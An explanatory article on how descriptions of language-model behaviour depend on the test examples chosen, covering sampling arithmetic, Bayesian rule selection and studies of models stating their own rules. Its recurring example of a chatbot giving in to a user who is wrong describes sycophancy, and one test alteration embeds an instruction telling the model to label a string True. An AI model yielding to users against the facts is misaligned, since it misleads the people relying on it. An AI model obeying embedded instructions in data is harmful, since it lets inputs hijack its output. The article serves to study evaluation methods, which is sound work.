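# Do descriptions of AI behaviour depend on the examples used in the test?

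## What does it mean for a description to depend on the test?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and reply with text. To learn how a model behaves, researchers can give it many inputs and count the outputs. They can also ask for a description in words, such as that the model tends to give in when a user objects, or that one part of its network responds to legal language. Descriptions are useful because people can read them quickly and apply them to inputs that nobody has tried.

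Most descriptions also depend on a particular set of examples. People chose both the inputs that the writer of the description saw and the inputs used to check it. A test's *evaluation distribution* is the kinds of inputs it contains and how often each kind appears. A different evaluation distribution might have led to a different description, or to a different grade for the same description, even with no change to the system.

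### Three kinds of description, and who writes them

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own behaviour, tendencies or reasons. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. A *self-prediction* is a self-report that says what the model would do on given inputs, so that someone can check it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, whether their reply to a certain prompt would be an odd or an even number, then ran that prompt separately to check. "I value honesty" is a self-report but not a self-prediction, because it doesn't specify an input on which it could be proved wrong.

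A *rule description* states in words the rule that maps a system's inputs to its outputs, such as "accept the message if it contains a digit". A *feature description* states in words what makes an internal part of a network active. The part may be a single neuron, which produces one number for each input, or a combination of neurons that researchers have extracted in the hope that it tracks one concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) considers a feature description good if it tells the reader which inputs produce high activity and which do not.

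Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, list three possible writers of a description: a person, a second model, or the model itself. Self-reports come from the model itself by definition. People used to write feature descriptions by inspecting neurons one at a time, which is impractical for a network with billions of parameters. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 writes and scores descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A second model can also describe whole systems. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), it reads paired responses from two versions of a model and describes how they seem to differ.

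A person or a second model describing an AI model's behaviour works mainly from the examples provided, but a model describing its own behaviour may also draw on its training data, which can include a lot of text about how AI assistants behave.

### A classifier and the word "lizard"

A small example, adapted from the rules that Sherburn and colleagues use, illustrates the remaining definitions. Suppose a classifier reads five-word strings, accepts those that contain the word "lizard" in any position, and rejects all others. Suppose also that "lizard" is always the first word in the test strings that contain it. The classifier accepts "lizard river lamp stone king" and rejects "river lamp stone king chair".

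Two descriptions fit every result in this test. The classifier could accept exactly the strings that contain "lizard", or exactly the strings that start with it. The "contains" rule is the right one, but the test gives no evidence for it over the other. To tell them apart, the tester needs a *discriminating example*, an input on which two candidate descriptions predict different behaviour. One such input is "river lamp lizard stone king", which the classifier would accept under the "contains" rule but reject under the "starts with" rule. A test is more likely to miss such strings when they are rare.

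### Four sets of inputs

A description of AI behaviour involves at least four sets of inputs, which can differ from one another, though people often speak of "the data" as if it were one set.

| Set of inputs | What it is | In the lizard case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the system learned its behaviour | Labelled strings with "lizard" in any position |
| Discovery examples | The inputs and outputs from which someone writes the description | Twenty strings, with "lizard" first wherever it occurs |
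| Scoring examples | The inputs and outputs on which someone grades the finished description | Twenty new strings of the same kind |
| Deployment distribution | The inputs the system meets in real use, with their real frequencies | Messages in which "lizard" is rare and can stand anywhere |

Researchers usually keep the examples used to write a description separate from those used to score it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, first record when a feature is active across a large body of text. They then show a second model some of the passages that activate the feature and have it write a description. A model then uses that description to tell active from inactive passages among different text. Oikarinen and colleagues state the general requirement that the two sets should not overlap, since a description can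 otherwise fit the quirks of the examples it came from. Pope and colleagues go further and split their data by prompt, so that near-identical responses to the same prompt cannot end up in both sets.

Separating the two sets does not help when both share the same skew. In the lizard case, the writer never saw any of the twenty new strings, yet the "starts with" rule still gets them all right. Holding examples back shows whether a description carries over to more inputs from the same source, but not whether it holds for inputs that source never supplies. Pope and colleagues therefore treat their collection of prompts as setting the range of topics that a comparison covers.

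Scoring examples can also differ greatly from the inputs a model receives in deployment, sometimes on purpose. Safety testers pick difficult, severe or adversarial prompts because they want to see failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the result "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". They instead sample real conversations uniformly from an earlier model's use and have the new model write the next reply. Their sample leaves out business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and any conversation with a file attached, so it represents only the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

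The same examples can serve as both training data and discovery examples. When a prompt lists labelled strings and then asks for the rule, the model learns the task from those strings and also uses them as evidence for describing it. With self-reports, there may be no discovery examples. Blandfort and Pawar give the model only a general description of a situation in some conditions, its own measured record in related situations in others, and the exact test questions in others.

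### Three kinds of dependence

A little notation helps here. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write *f*(*x*) for what a neuron does on input *x* and *c*(*x*) for what a description predicts. One measure of how well the two match is the probability that they agree:

sim(*f*, *c*) = P(*f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*))

The probability is over inputs *x* drawn from some distribution. Nobody can try every input, so researchers estimate it as the share of their examples on which *f* and *c* agree. The same notation works for the classifier, with *f*(*x*) as "accept" or "reject". Changing the examples can change the outputs of *f*, the writer's choice of *c*, or the score of a fixed *c*.

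**The system behaves differently on different inputs.** Suppose a classifier accepts exactly those strings that contain "lizard". If half the strings in a test contain the word, it accepts half of them, and if one in a hundred does, it accepts one in a hundred. The two sets differ in their *base rate*, the share of examples in a set that belong to a given class. "Accepts about half of its inputs" is therefore true on the first set and wrong on the second, although the classifier follows the same rule on both. Similarly, a chatbot might yield to objections about tax law but hold firm on arithmetic, and its overall rate of yielding would then depend on how many questions of each sort the tester asked.

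**The description changes when the discovery examples change.** A writer who sees only strings with "lizard" in front may well settle on the "starts with" rule, but would settle on "contains" after seeing strings with the word in every position. The classifier's output on any particular string is the same in both cases. Yan and colleagues use *stability* to mean that researchers get the same description when they probe the neuron with different datasets. They distinguish this from *faithfulness*, which is whether the description captures what the neuron really does. A description can be stable without being faithful. For example, if five test builders all put "lizard" first, five writers may agree on the same wrong rule.

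**The same description of the same network can get a different score when the scoring examples change.** Oikarinen and colleagues write the score as a function of the network, the dataset and the text of the description. The dataset could be, for example, any of three sets of strings. Set A has 100 strings, of which 50 start with "lizard" and 50 lack the word. Set B also has 100 strings, 50 of them without the word, but in the other 50 the word is spread evenly over the five positions. Set C has 1,000 strings, of which only ten contain "lizard", two in each position.

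| Description of the classifier | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the strings that contain "lizard" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts exactly the strings that start with "lizard" | 100% | 60% | 99.2% |
| Rejects everything | 50% | 50% | 99.0% |

Sets B and C contain the same kinds of strings and differ only in how often each kind appears. That difference alone raises the "starts with" rule's score from 60% to 99.2%. The higher score means little, because a description that ignores the word "lizard" entirely does almost as well (bottom row). Binder and colleagues guard against this in tests of self-prediction by comparing a model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always answering "even" is right 80% of the time without any knowledge of the particular sequence.

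### When is dependence an error?

A system that behaves differently in two settings should get two different descriptions, so a description's dependence on the test is often not a flaw. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, whose safety record always comes from certain roads, regions and weather. According to the paper, the deployment distribution defines the population that a claim is about, so naming the domain is part of making the claim.

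Descriptions of a model's features can also depend on the test. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global concepts from dataset-level concepts. A direction in a language model's internal space tracks a global concept throughout that space, but tracks a dataset-level concept only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A description of a dataset-level concept can be true of encyclopaedia articles and false of novels, in which case it should specify that it applies to encyclopaedia articles.

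The same is true of the "starts with" rule. It accurately summarises the classifier's behaviour on strings where "lizard" never appears later, but as a statement of the classifier's rule it is a *spurious description*, one that reflects how the test was built rather than the system it is supposed to describe. The word "starts" is there only because the test builder never put "lizard" later in a string.

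*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known case of this kind, in which a standard analysis of brain scans from a dead salmon seemed to find responses to human emotions. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong, and the lizard case can illustrate each. The first is estimation error, where a small sample has, by chance, "lizard" first every time, and a larger sample from the same source would fix the problem. The second is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. This happens when the source never puts the word anywhere else, so more strings from it would not help. The third is misspecification, which arises if the writer may only propose rules about the first word, so that even the best permitted description fits poorly. Finally, someone may measure a different quantity from the one the claim is about,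 as when a tester reports agreement on lizard-first strings as evidence about strings in general.

It matters which of these has happened because collecting more examples of the same sort, a natural response, fixes only estimation error. OpenAI gives a related warning that even its high-scoring neuron descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they describe only a correlation.

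No test can remove the problem completely. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a classifier that seems to detect "lizard" might actually accept any string containing "lizard" or "zyrpluk", an invented word that no tester would think to include. They therefore use a practical standard, counting a description as faithful if it is accurate on a wide enough range of held-out inputs, including ones deliberately altered, for instance by changing a word's capitalisation or replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato".

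### Reading a self-report as evidence

Self-reports are attractive where behaviour is hard to test, but they are also risky there because they are hard to check. Blandfort and Pawar observe that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long tasks involving tools are especially expensive to test. A developer may want to fill the gap by asking the model what it would do. Binder and colleagues also suggest that a model capable of introspection could report its beliefs and goals, or internal states that bear on its moral status. There may be no simple behaviour to compare those reports with.

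Readers of a self-report almost always extend it to new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, build their method around this habit. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. The paper defines an explanation's precision as the share of such inferences that match what the model then does, counting only the inputs for which the explanation supports an inference. Precision depends on which further questions the tester asks the model, just as the score of the "starts with" rule depends on the strings.

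Suppose a model reports that it rarely gives in to a user who is wrong, and a developer confirms this on a few hundred arithmetic questions. The developer has learned something about how the model handles arithmetic, but if most real users ask about medical symptoms or contract terms, the check doesn't show how it behaves in the important cases. This gap is easy to miss because the self-report is worded generally.

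The statement might also be accurate just because most AI assistants behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar test for this with a *generic-subject control*, in which they ask the same question about AI systems in general instead of the model being tested. If the generic answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, the self-report may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself.

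*The Quine Test* (2026) concludes that self-reports need independent behavioural validation before anyone treats them as a specification of how a model chooses. That validation needs independently chosen inputs as well as an independent tester. If a second laboratory checked the "starts with" rule on its own strings but again put "lizard" first in each one, it would confirm the rule without testing whether the word's position matters.

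## Why can the frequency of examples change the description?

If a test's source always puts "lizard" first, no number of strings from it will distinguish the "contains" rule from the "starts with" rule. More often, the source can supply an example that distinguishes them but rarely does. The tester's conclusion then depends partly on luck and partly on sample size, and we can calculate how much with basic probability. The same mathematics explains why a writer who has seen no such example may still favour one rule, and why a description that does well on a balanced test can be wrong most of the time when the behaviour is rare.

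### The error of a description

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define the error of a prediction rule as the probability that it gives the wrong label to a randomly drawn input. The definition also works for a description, provided that someone can turn the description into predictions. Let *f* be the system, *h* the description (written *c* above) and *D* the distribution that the inputs come from:

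error of *h* under *D* = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from *D*

This is one minus the agreement score from the previous section, so it depends on the distribution in the same way.

In the textbook's setting, the learner knows neither *D* nor *f* and sees only a sample, so a rule that fits the sample perfectly can still do poorly under *D*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of someone learning to recognise tasty papayas, who memorises every fruit tasted so far and predicts that all others will taste bad. If half of all papayas are tasty, this rule has a true error of one half, despite making no mistakes on the sample. The equivalent description of the classifier would list the strings it accepted in the test and say that it rejects everything else.

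More data would soon expose the errors in that description. But no amount of data from *D* can distinguish two descriptions that agree on every input *D* can produce, because both will always get the same score. If one is exactly right, the other also has zero error under *D*. Any reason to prefer one must come from elsewhere, such as background knowledge, an inspection of the network, or inputs that *D* leaves out.

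*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) describes a small example in which ChatGPT was given the pairs Cat→10 and Fish→25 and asked for the number that goes with Bird. ChatGPT replied that infinitely many rules fit. After two more pairs, Deer→17 and Dog→13, it stated a single rule: multiply the number of letters by the first letter's position in the alphabet, then add one. That rule gives 9 for Bird. It is simple, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a rule that adds two instead of one for words beginning with B fits the four pairs equally well and gives 10.

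### How often does a test miss the discriminating example?

Let *q* be the share of discriminating examples in *D*, meaning the probability that a random input is one on which two descriptions disagree. If one description is exactly right, *q* is also the error of the other. A single draw misses these inputs with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

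To keep this risk at or below *r*, the tester needs at least ln *r* / ln(1 − *q*) examples. For a 5% risk and a small *q*, that is roughly 3/*q*. One version of the dataset from Sherburn and colleagues has 32 labelled strings in each prompt, so 32 is a realistic number to try.

| Share of discriminating examples | Chance that 32 examples include none | Examples needed for a 5% risk | Examples needed for a 1% risk |
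|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 72.5% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 19.4% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 29 | 44 |

In the lizard case, discriminating strings make up 40% of Set B and 0.8% of Set C. Thirty-two draws from a source with Set C's proportions would include no discriminating strings 77% of the time. With Set B's proportions, the chance is below one in ten million.

A rival description that is hard to rule out under *D* also does little harm under *D*. If *q* is 1%, the wrong description still gives the correct answer on 99% of inputs. It does more harm when someone uses it where discriminating inputs are more common. Suppose they make up 1% of the test but 30% of deployment. The wrong description will probably pass a 32-example test without a mistake, but it will be wrong on 30% of inputs in deployment.

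Writers usually have to rule out more than one wrong candidate. If there are *K* wrong candidates, each with an error of at least *q*, the chance that at least one of them fits all *n* examples is at most *K*(1 − *q*)ⁿ. For an error of 5% and a risk of 5%, ruling out one candidate takes 59 examples, a thousand takes about 200, and a million takes fewer than 340. This slow growth is fairly encouraging, but the bound requires a list of candidates fixed before anyone sees the data, and it only limits the error under the distribution that supplied the examples.

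The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. Test builders often produce prompts by filling in templates or rewording a few originals, and near-copies add little information. If 32 strings are eight strings repeated four times each, the chance of missing a 10% class is 43%, not 3%. To avoid relying on luck, Sherburn and colleagues deliberately altered the strings in half the examples in the version of their dataset where models learn from the prompt alone, because ordinary strings would fit more than one rule.

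### Choosing among the rules that survive

Several explanations often fit the same observations. In a survey of rule discovery with language models, He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, give the example of coming home to a wet floor, which could mean a leaking pipe or spilled water. Most people would guess whichever happens more often in their home. Bayesian reasoning makes this kind of guess precise. A Bayesian learner gives each rule *h* a prior probability, P(*h*), before seeing any examples. After seeing examples *X*, it updates:

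P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The left side is the posterior probability, which is how plausible the rule is given the examples. The likelihood, P(*X* | *h*), is how probable those examples would be if the rule were true, so it depends on how someone chose them.

In what psychologists call *strong sampling*, the examples come from within the concept, as when a teacher picks three even numbers at random to illustrate "even". *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the likelihood. If a concept *h* has |*h*| members, each equally likely to be picked, then *n* examples that all belong to it have probability 1/|*h*|ⁿ. The size principle follows from this formula: among concepts that contain all the examples, smaller ones have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

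Under *weak sampling*, someone picks inputs without regard to the concept and then finds out whether each one belongs to it. The labelled examples are equally probable under every rule that fits them, so they give no reason to prefer a narrower rule over a broader one.

In the number game, a standard psychology task, a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player sees a few of them and judges which others it would produce. Suppose the only candidate rules are "even numbers", with 50 members, and "multiples of ten", with 10, and the player starts out 90% confident in "even numbers". The examples are all multiples of ten, such as 30, 60 and 80. Under strong sampling, each example is five times as probable if the rule is "multiples of ten", so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by five.

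| Examples seen | Probability of "multiples of ten", strong sampling | Probability of "multiples of ten", weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 10% |

Both rules allow all of these examples, so none of them is discriminating. A learner that assumes strong sampling still changes its description after the second example. To predict whether the program would produce 44, which is even but not a multiple of ten, a Bayesian learner adds up the probabilities of the rules that allow it. After three examples, this total is 7% under strong sampling and 90% under weak sampling. Under either assumption, learning the program's real answer for 44 would show which rule is correct.

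The same reasoning can lead a careful writer to the wrong rule for the lizard classifier. About five times as many five-word strings contain "lizard" as start with it. Suppose the writer sees ten accepted strings, all starting with "lizard", and assumes they are a random sample of everything the classifier accepts. The odds of "starts with" over "contains" then rise by a factor of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. But the test builder put the word first out of habit. A writer who knew this would ignore the pattern and might well guess "contains". The same strings can therefore lead to different descriptions, depending on how the writer thinks they were chosen.

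Tests that contain a fixed number of accepted strings make this mistake more likely. The builder has to look for strings that the classifier accepts, so the accepted half resembles strong sampling. But the builder rarely picks these strings evenly from all those that qualify.

### Do language models choose rules this way?

The calculations so far describe an ideal learner, and there is some reason to compare language models with one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the behaviour of networks trained on a mixture of tasks as an average over possible solutions, weighted by posterior probability. This approach predicted the networks' behaviour well throughout training.

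In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) varied only the share of examples that could identify a hidden task. Each prompt contained worked examples of this task, which was always addition but could have been subtraction or multiplication. All arithmetic was modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counted. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three tasks, so it doesn't show which one is being used. Another 242 pairs give a different answer under each task, which makes them identifying examples. The researchers kept the number of examples the same and made 5% of the answers wrong at random.

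When a quarter of the examples were identifying and the prompt contained eight examples, an ideal Bayesian learner still gave the two wrong tasks a combined probability of 7.5% on average. Most of this follows from the missed-example formula. There is a 10% chance (0.75⁸) that none of the eight examples is identifying, and the learner then divides its belief equally among the three tasks, which puts two thirds of it on the wrong ones. This contributes 6.7 percentage points, and the random errors account for the rest.

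Tong and colleagues also trained five small transformers, networks with the same basic design as large language models, to do the task. With eight examples, their average error was 45% when a quarter of the examples were identifying, 25% when half were, and 6% when all were. This is direct evidence that frequency alone can change which rule a network appears to follow. However, the networks did far worse than the ideal learner, so the formula describes how much ambiguity the examples leave, not how often a real network will make errors. The experiment measured the networks' answers to new problems. It did not ask them to state the rule, and a stated rule might not change in the same way as the answers.

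A second experiment by Tong and colleagues used two of Alibaba's Qwen language models and changed the kind of example instead of the frequency. In one task, the models saw countries paired with sports and had to name the sport for a new country. One pool of pairs fitted several rules, while the other pointed more clearly to one. With eight examples, the larger model was right 20% of the time with the ambiguous pool and 60% with the clearer pool. Its accuracy with two ambiguous examples had been 27%, so increasing the number to eight did not help.

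Evidence on the size principle is mixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. When asked directly, the models showed no strong preference for the narrowest rule. Asked whether the program would produce a given number, Llama-3-8B answered "yes" 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people. But when the prompt listed each number's properties (for instance, that 64 is even, a square and a power of two), GPT-4o's preference for narrow rules grew with the number of examples, much as people's did.

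Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, got a different result with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They compared its choices with several versions of a Bayesian model. The version without the size principle fitted worst, and the best-fitting version ignores priors and picks the rule with the highest likelihood. Under strong sampling, that rule is the smallest set that contains the examples, which would explain why o1-mini, shown one number, rarely accepted any other. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B gave less structured answers in this study too. Perhaps a model applies the size principle only when its own reasoning or a hint in the prompt leads it to consider the candidate rules. That would fit both studies, but neither tested it across the same set of models.

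More recent models can also adopt a rule on little evidence. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of the number game in which the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 18% of the 11 human participants thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. The researchers picked this case because people and models disagreed sharply, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

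People don't apply the size principle reliably either. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow it more often when explicitly told to assume strong sampling, but still not consistently. Someone testing a model therefore can't assume that the writer of a description, whether human or AI, will draw the ideal conclusion from the examples.

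### Why rare behaviour makes a good description look bad

Frequency also matters when there are plenty of examples and no relevant behaviour has been overlooked. Suppose a description predicts when a chatbot will give in to a user who is wrong. It correctly identifies 90% of the conversations in which the chatbot gives in, but wrongly flags 10% of those in which the chatbot holds firm. The table shows the results for two sets of 10,000 conversations.

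| | Chatbot gives in half the time | Chatbot gives in 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where it gives in | 5,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged correctly | 4,500 | 90 |
| Conversations where it holds firm | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged wrongly | 500 | 990 |
| Share of all flags that are right | 90% | 8.3% |

The description distinguishes the two kinds of conversation equally well in both sets. But in the second set, the chatbot holds firm so often that only about one flag in twelve is correct. A developer who relied on the balanced test would expect nine in ten to be correct.

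Overall agreement doesn't show the change, because the description is right about 90% of conversations in both sets. Padmanabhan and colleagues had a similar problem with rare classes such as powers of two, which make up only seven of the numbers from 1 to 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are right. For the chatbot description, F1 drops from 0.90 to 0.15. F1 shows the problem, but it also depends on the base rate, so a score from one test can't simply be applied to another.

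Base rates can also change which description a tester chooses. Suppose that a second, more cautious description catches only half of the cases but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest. In the balanced set, it agrees with the chatbot's behaviour 74.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the first description. In the second set, it agrees 98.5% of the time, more often than the first description does. An automated procedure that keeps whichever description agrees best would switch to the cautious one when the base rate fell below about 18%, even if the chatbot still responded to any given conversation in the same way.

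This arithmetic assumes that a description catches the same share of cases, and wrongly flags the same share of non-cases, in both tests. That is true of the "starts with" rule on Sets B and C. In each set, the rule catches 20% of the strings that contain "lizard" and never flags one that doesn't, so a tester could calculate its score on one set from its score on the other by reweighting the two classes. The assumption fails when either set is compared with Set A, where the rule catches every case even though the base rate is the same as in Set B.

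## Do stated rules change with the labelled examples shown?

The small networks that Tong and colleagues trained could only output answers, but a language model can also state its rule in words. Researchers can show a model labelled examples in a prompt and then ask it to label a new one, state the rule, or do both. Several experiments show that the examples affect the labels a model gives, and a few suggest that they also affect the rule it states. None of these experiments isolates the effect of frequency on the stated rule.

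### Testing whether a model can state its rule

Sherburn and colleagues built ArticulateRules, the dataset behind the lizard example, to test whether a model that follows a rule can also state it. The dataset has 29 rule templates, which the paper calls rule functions. Some are simple, such as "contains the word W", while others combine conditions, such as "repeats the word W and is in alphabetical order". Each ordinary input is a string of five lower-case words or digits, labelled True or False.

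The model does three tasks. In the classification task, it reads a list of labelled strings and labels a new one. In the multiple-choice task, it reads a similar list and picks between two stated rules, only one of which fits. In the free-form task, it has to write the rule without being given options.

If "dog" appears only in lower case, the examples can't show whether "DOG" would count. The researchers therefore wrote 15 kinds of alteration, including changes of case, misspellings, synonyms, extra spaces and moved words. One kind replaces the string with an instruction to the model, such as a request to label it True. When the model had to learn the rule from the prompt alone, altered strings made up half of each prompt. To test a model on one kind of alteration, they left that kind out of the prompt.

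The paper measures how well models state a rule when the examples are enough to identify it. It does not compare this even split with other mixes, so its results don't show whether the stated rule changes as altered strings become rarer.

In the main test, each prompt had 64 labelled strings, and the researchers scored each model on the three rules it classified best. Curie is a smaller version of GPT-3.

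| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right rule of two | States the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4, but it could rarely state the rule and did no better than guessing when choosing between two rules. GPT-4's 72% covers only its three best rules, so it is a favourable figure.

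More discriminating examples might not have helped much. The researchers read 200 of the free-form answers, including all those from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that every wrong rule contradicted examples already in the prompt. The prompts contained enough evidence to reject these rules, but the models failed to use it.

Sherburn and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on labelled strings until it correctly labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. Asked to state those rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct statements of nine rules, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the rules correctly, and it stated the other three correctly 40%, 15% and 5% of the time. It often named the right word but the wrong condition. For a rule that accepts inputs ending in "sharp", it wrote that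 the input contains "sharp" and a noun. The researchers suggest that the extra training may have attached a classifier to the network that the model had no way to describe, but they did not test this.

Most of this work was finished by June 2023, so the scores can't represent current models. Models' difficulty in stating rules learned in training may have lasted longer. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a later post that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader, trains models on tasks such as chess puzzles and then asks them in a separate conversation to explain the rules. It concludes that models struggle to put their internal reasoning into words.

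### When the examples fit two rules

ArticulateRules tries to leave only one plausible rule, but Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts that fit two rules equally well. In one, every review labelled 1 was positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 was negative and about a restaurant, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The researchers then asked for labels on examples where the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, to see which feature the model had used. GPT-3 followed sentiment 92% of the time.

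Each prompt had 16 ambiguous examples, eight per label, in random order. The team tested two versions of GPT-3 on several pairs of features, using 1,200 test examples per pair in which the two features pointed to different labels. Both versions usually preferred sentiment to features such as length or punctuation. Given the same prompts on tasks that compared two pieces of text, the version trained to follow instructions preferred the meaning-based feature that the dataset was designed to test, while the older version leaned towards shallow ones such as shared words.

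One condition replaced half of the 16 ambiguous examples with discriminating ones. Only one of the two features then fitted the whole prompt, so a learner that chose the feature that fitted would have scored 100%. When the intended feature was the less usual one, the instruction-trained version's agreement with it rose only from 31% to 52% on average. The change varied a lot between features. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model's use of genre (government text or fiction) rose from 29% to 66%, but its use of negation words stayed at about 35%. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the genre raised agreement to 95%, even though the examples were still ambiguous.

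This is direct evidence that the share of discriminating examples can change a model's labels, since the number of examples stayed at 16. It also shows that eight clear examples may not be enough to overcome a preference from training. But Si and colleagues measured only behaviour and never asked the models to state their rule. A model that labels reviews by sentiment could still say, if asked, that it labels them by topic.

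### The pull of frequent labels

The label counts in a prompt can affect a model's answers even when they give no evidence about which rule is right. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) defines *majority-label bias* as a model's tendency to give the most frequent label among its examples. *Recency bias* is a similar tendency to favour the labels that come last. Si and colleagues guarded against both by balancing the labels, shuffling the examples and applying a correction called contextual calibration. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the tester replaces the input with something empty of content, such as "N/A", and measures which label the model favours. Any preference must come from the prompt or the model, so the tester can adjust for it.

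The mix of labels in a prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images, increasing the share of examples with positive labels while keeping the number of examples fixed. The models gave the positive label more often as that share rose, and the relationship was nearly linear in most cases.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports a less regular pattern in a model used as a judge. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a video system's answers with reference answers and replied Yes or No. Its prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers changed how many of them had the verdict Yes while keeping the answers to be judged the same. For comparison, two people judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements.

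| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58% | 64% |
| Two Yes, two No (two sets of examples) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86% | 83% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra Yes examples raised acceptance to 20 to 30 points above the human figure, but extra No examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards Yes, so the extra No examples only cancelled that bias. The evidence is thin, because only one set of examples had extra Yes verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. However, a test with a single example gave a similar result, with scores five to seven points higher when the example's verdict was Yes than when it was No.

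This pull might not affect a stated rule. The judge's verdict is whichever of "Yes" and "No" gets the higher score from the network, so a small pull towards one word can flip it. Stating a rule such as "accept the answer if it means the same as the reference" doesn't require a choice between those words, so the same pull might leave the rule unchanged. But a model that labels first and explains afterwards may state a rule that fits its skewed labels. Label balance also changes the evidence. If 60 of 64 strings are accepted, the model sees only four rejected ones, and many overly broad rules will fit.

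### When the model states a rule and applies it

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 labelled objects such as "medium blue rectangle". They asked it to state a rule that would explain the labels and then label a new set of objects in the same reply. They translated the stated rules into code to check them. For 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not", 96% of the model's labels agreed with the rule it had just stated.

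Yet only 44% of the model's final rules fitted every label it had been shown, which the paper counts as a match with the true rule. For the 78 harder rules that compared objects with each other, such as "same shape as a yellow object", none of the model's final rules did. Agreement between a model's stated rule and its own labels is therefore poor evidence that either is right. The 44% also depends on the examples, because a wrong rule counts as a match if it fits every example shown.

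*MatheMagic* (2025) also uses altered arithmetic to check separately whether a model's proposed rule is correct and whether it reproduces the examples. Finding the rule was harder than applying it. Most models did better when given the rule and no examples than when given 512 examples and no rule.

Two of the rules that Loo and colleagues used allow a small natural experiment because they are logically the same. "If it is a circle, it is blue" and "if it is not blue, it is not a circle" both accept everything except circles of other colours, but each came with its own list of about 75 randomly drawn objects. GPT-4 stated a correct version of the rule from one list, while from the other it stated "rectangle or triangle", which wrongly rejects blue circles. That rule agreed with 93% of the labels, so GPT-4 must have been shown about five blue circles (the remaining 7%) that its rule left out.

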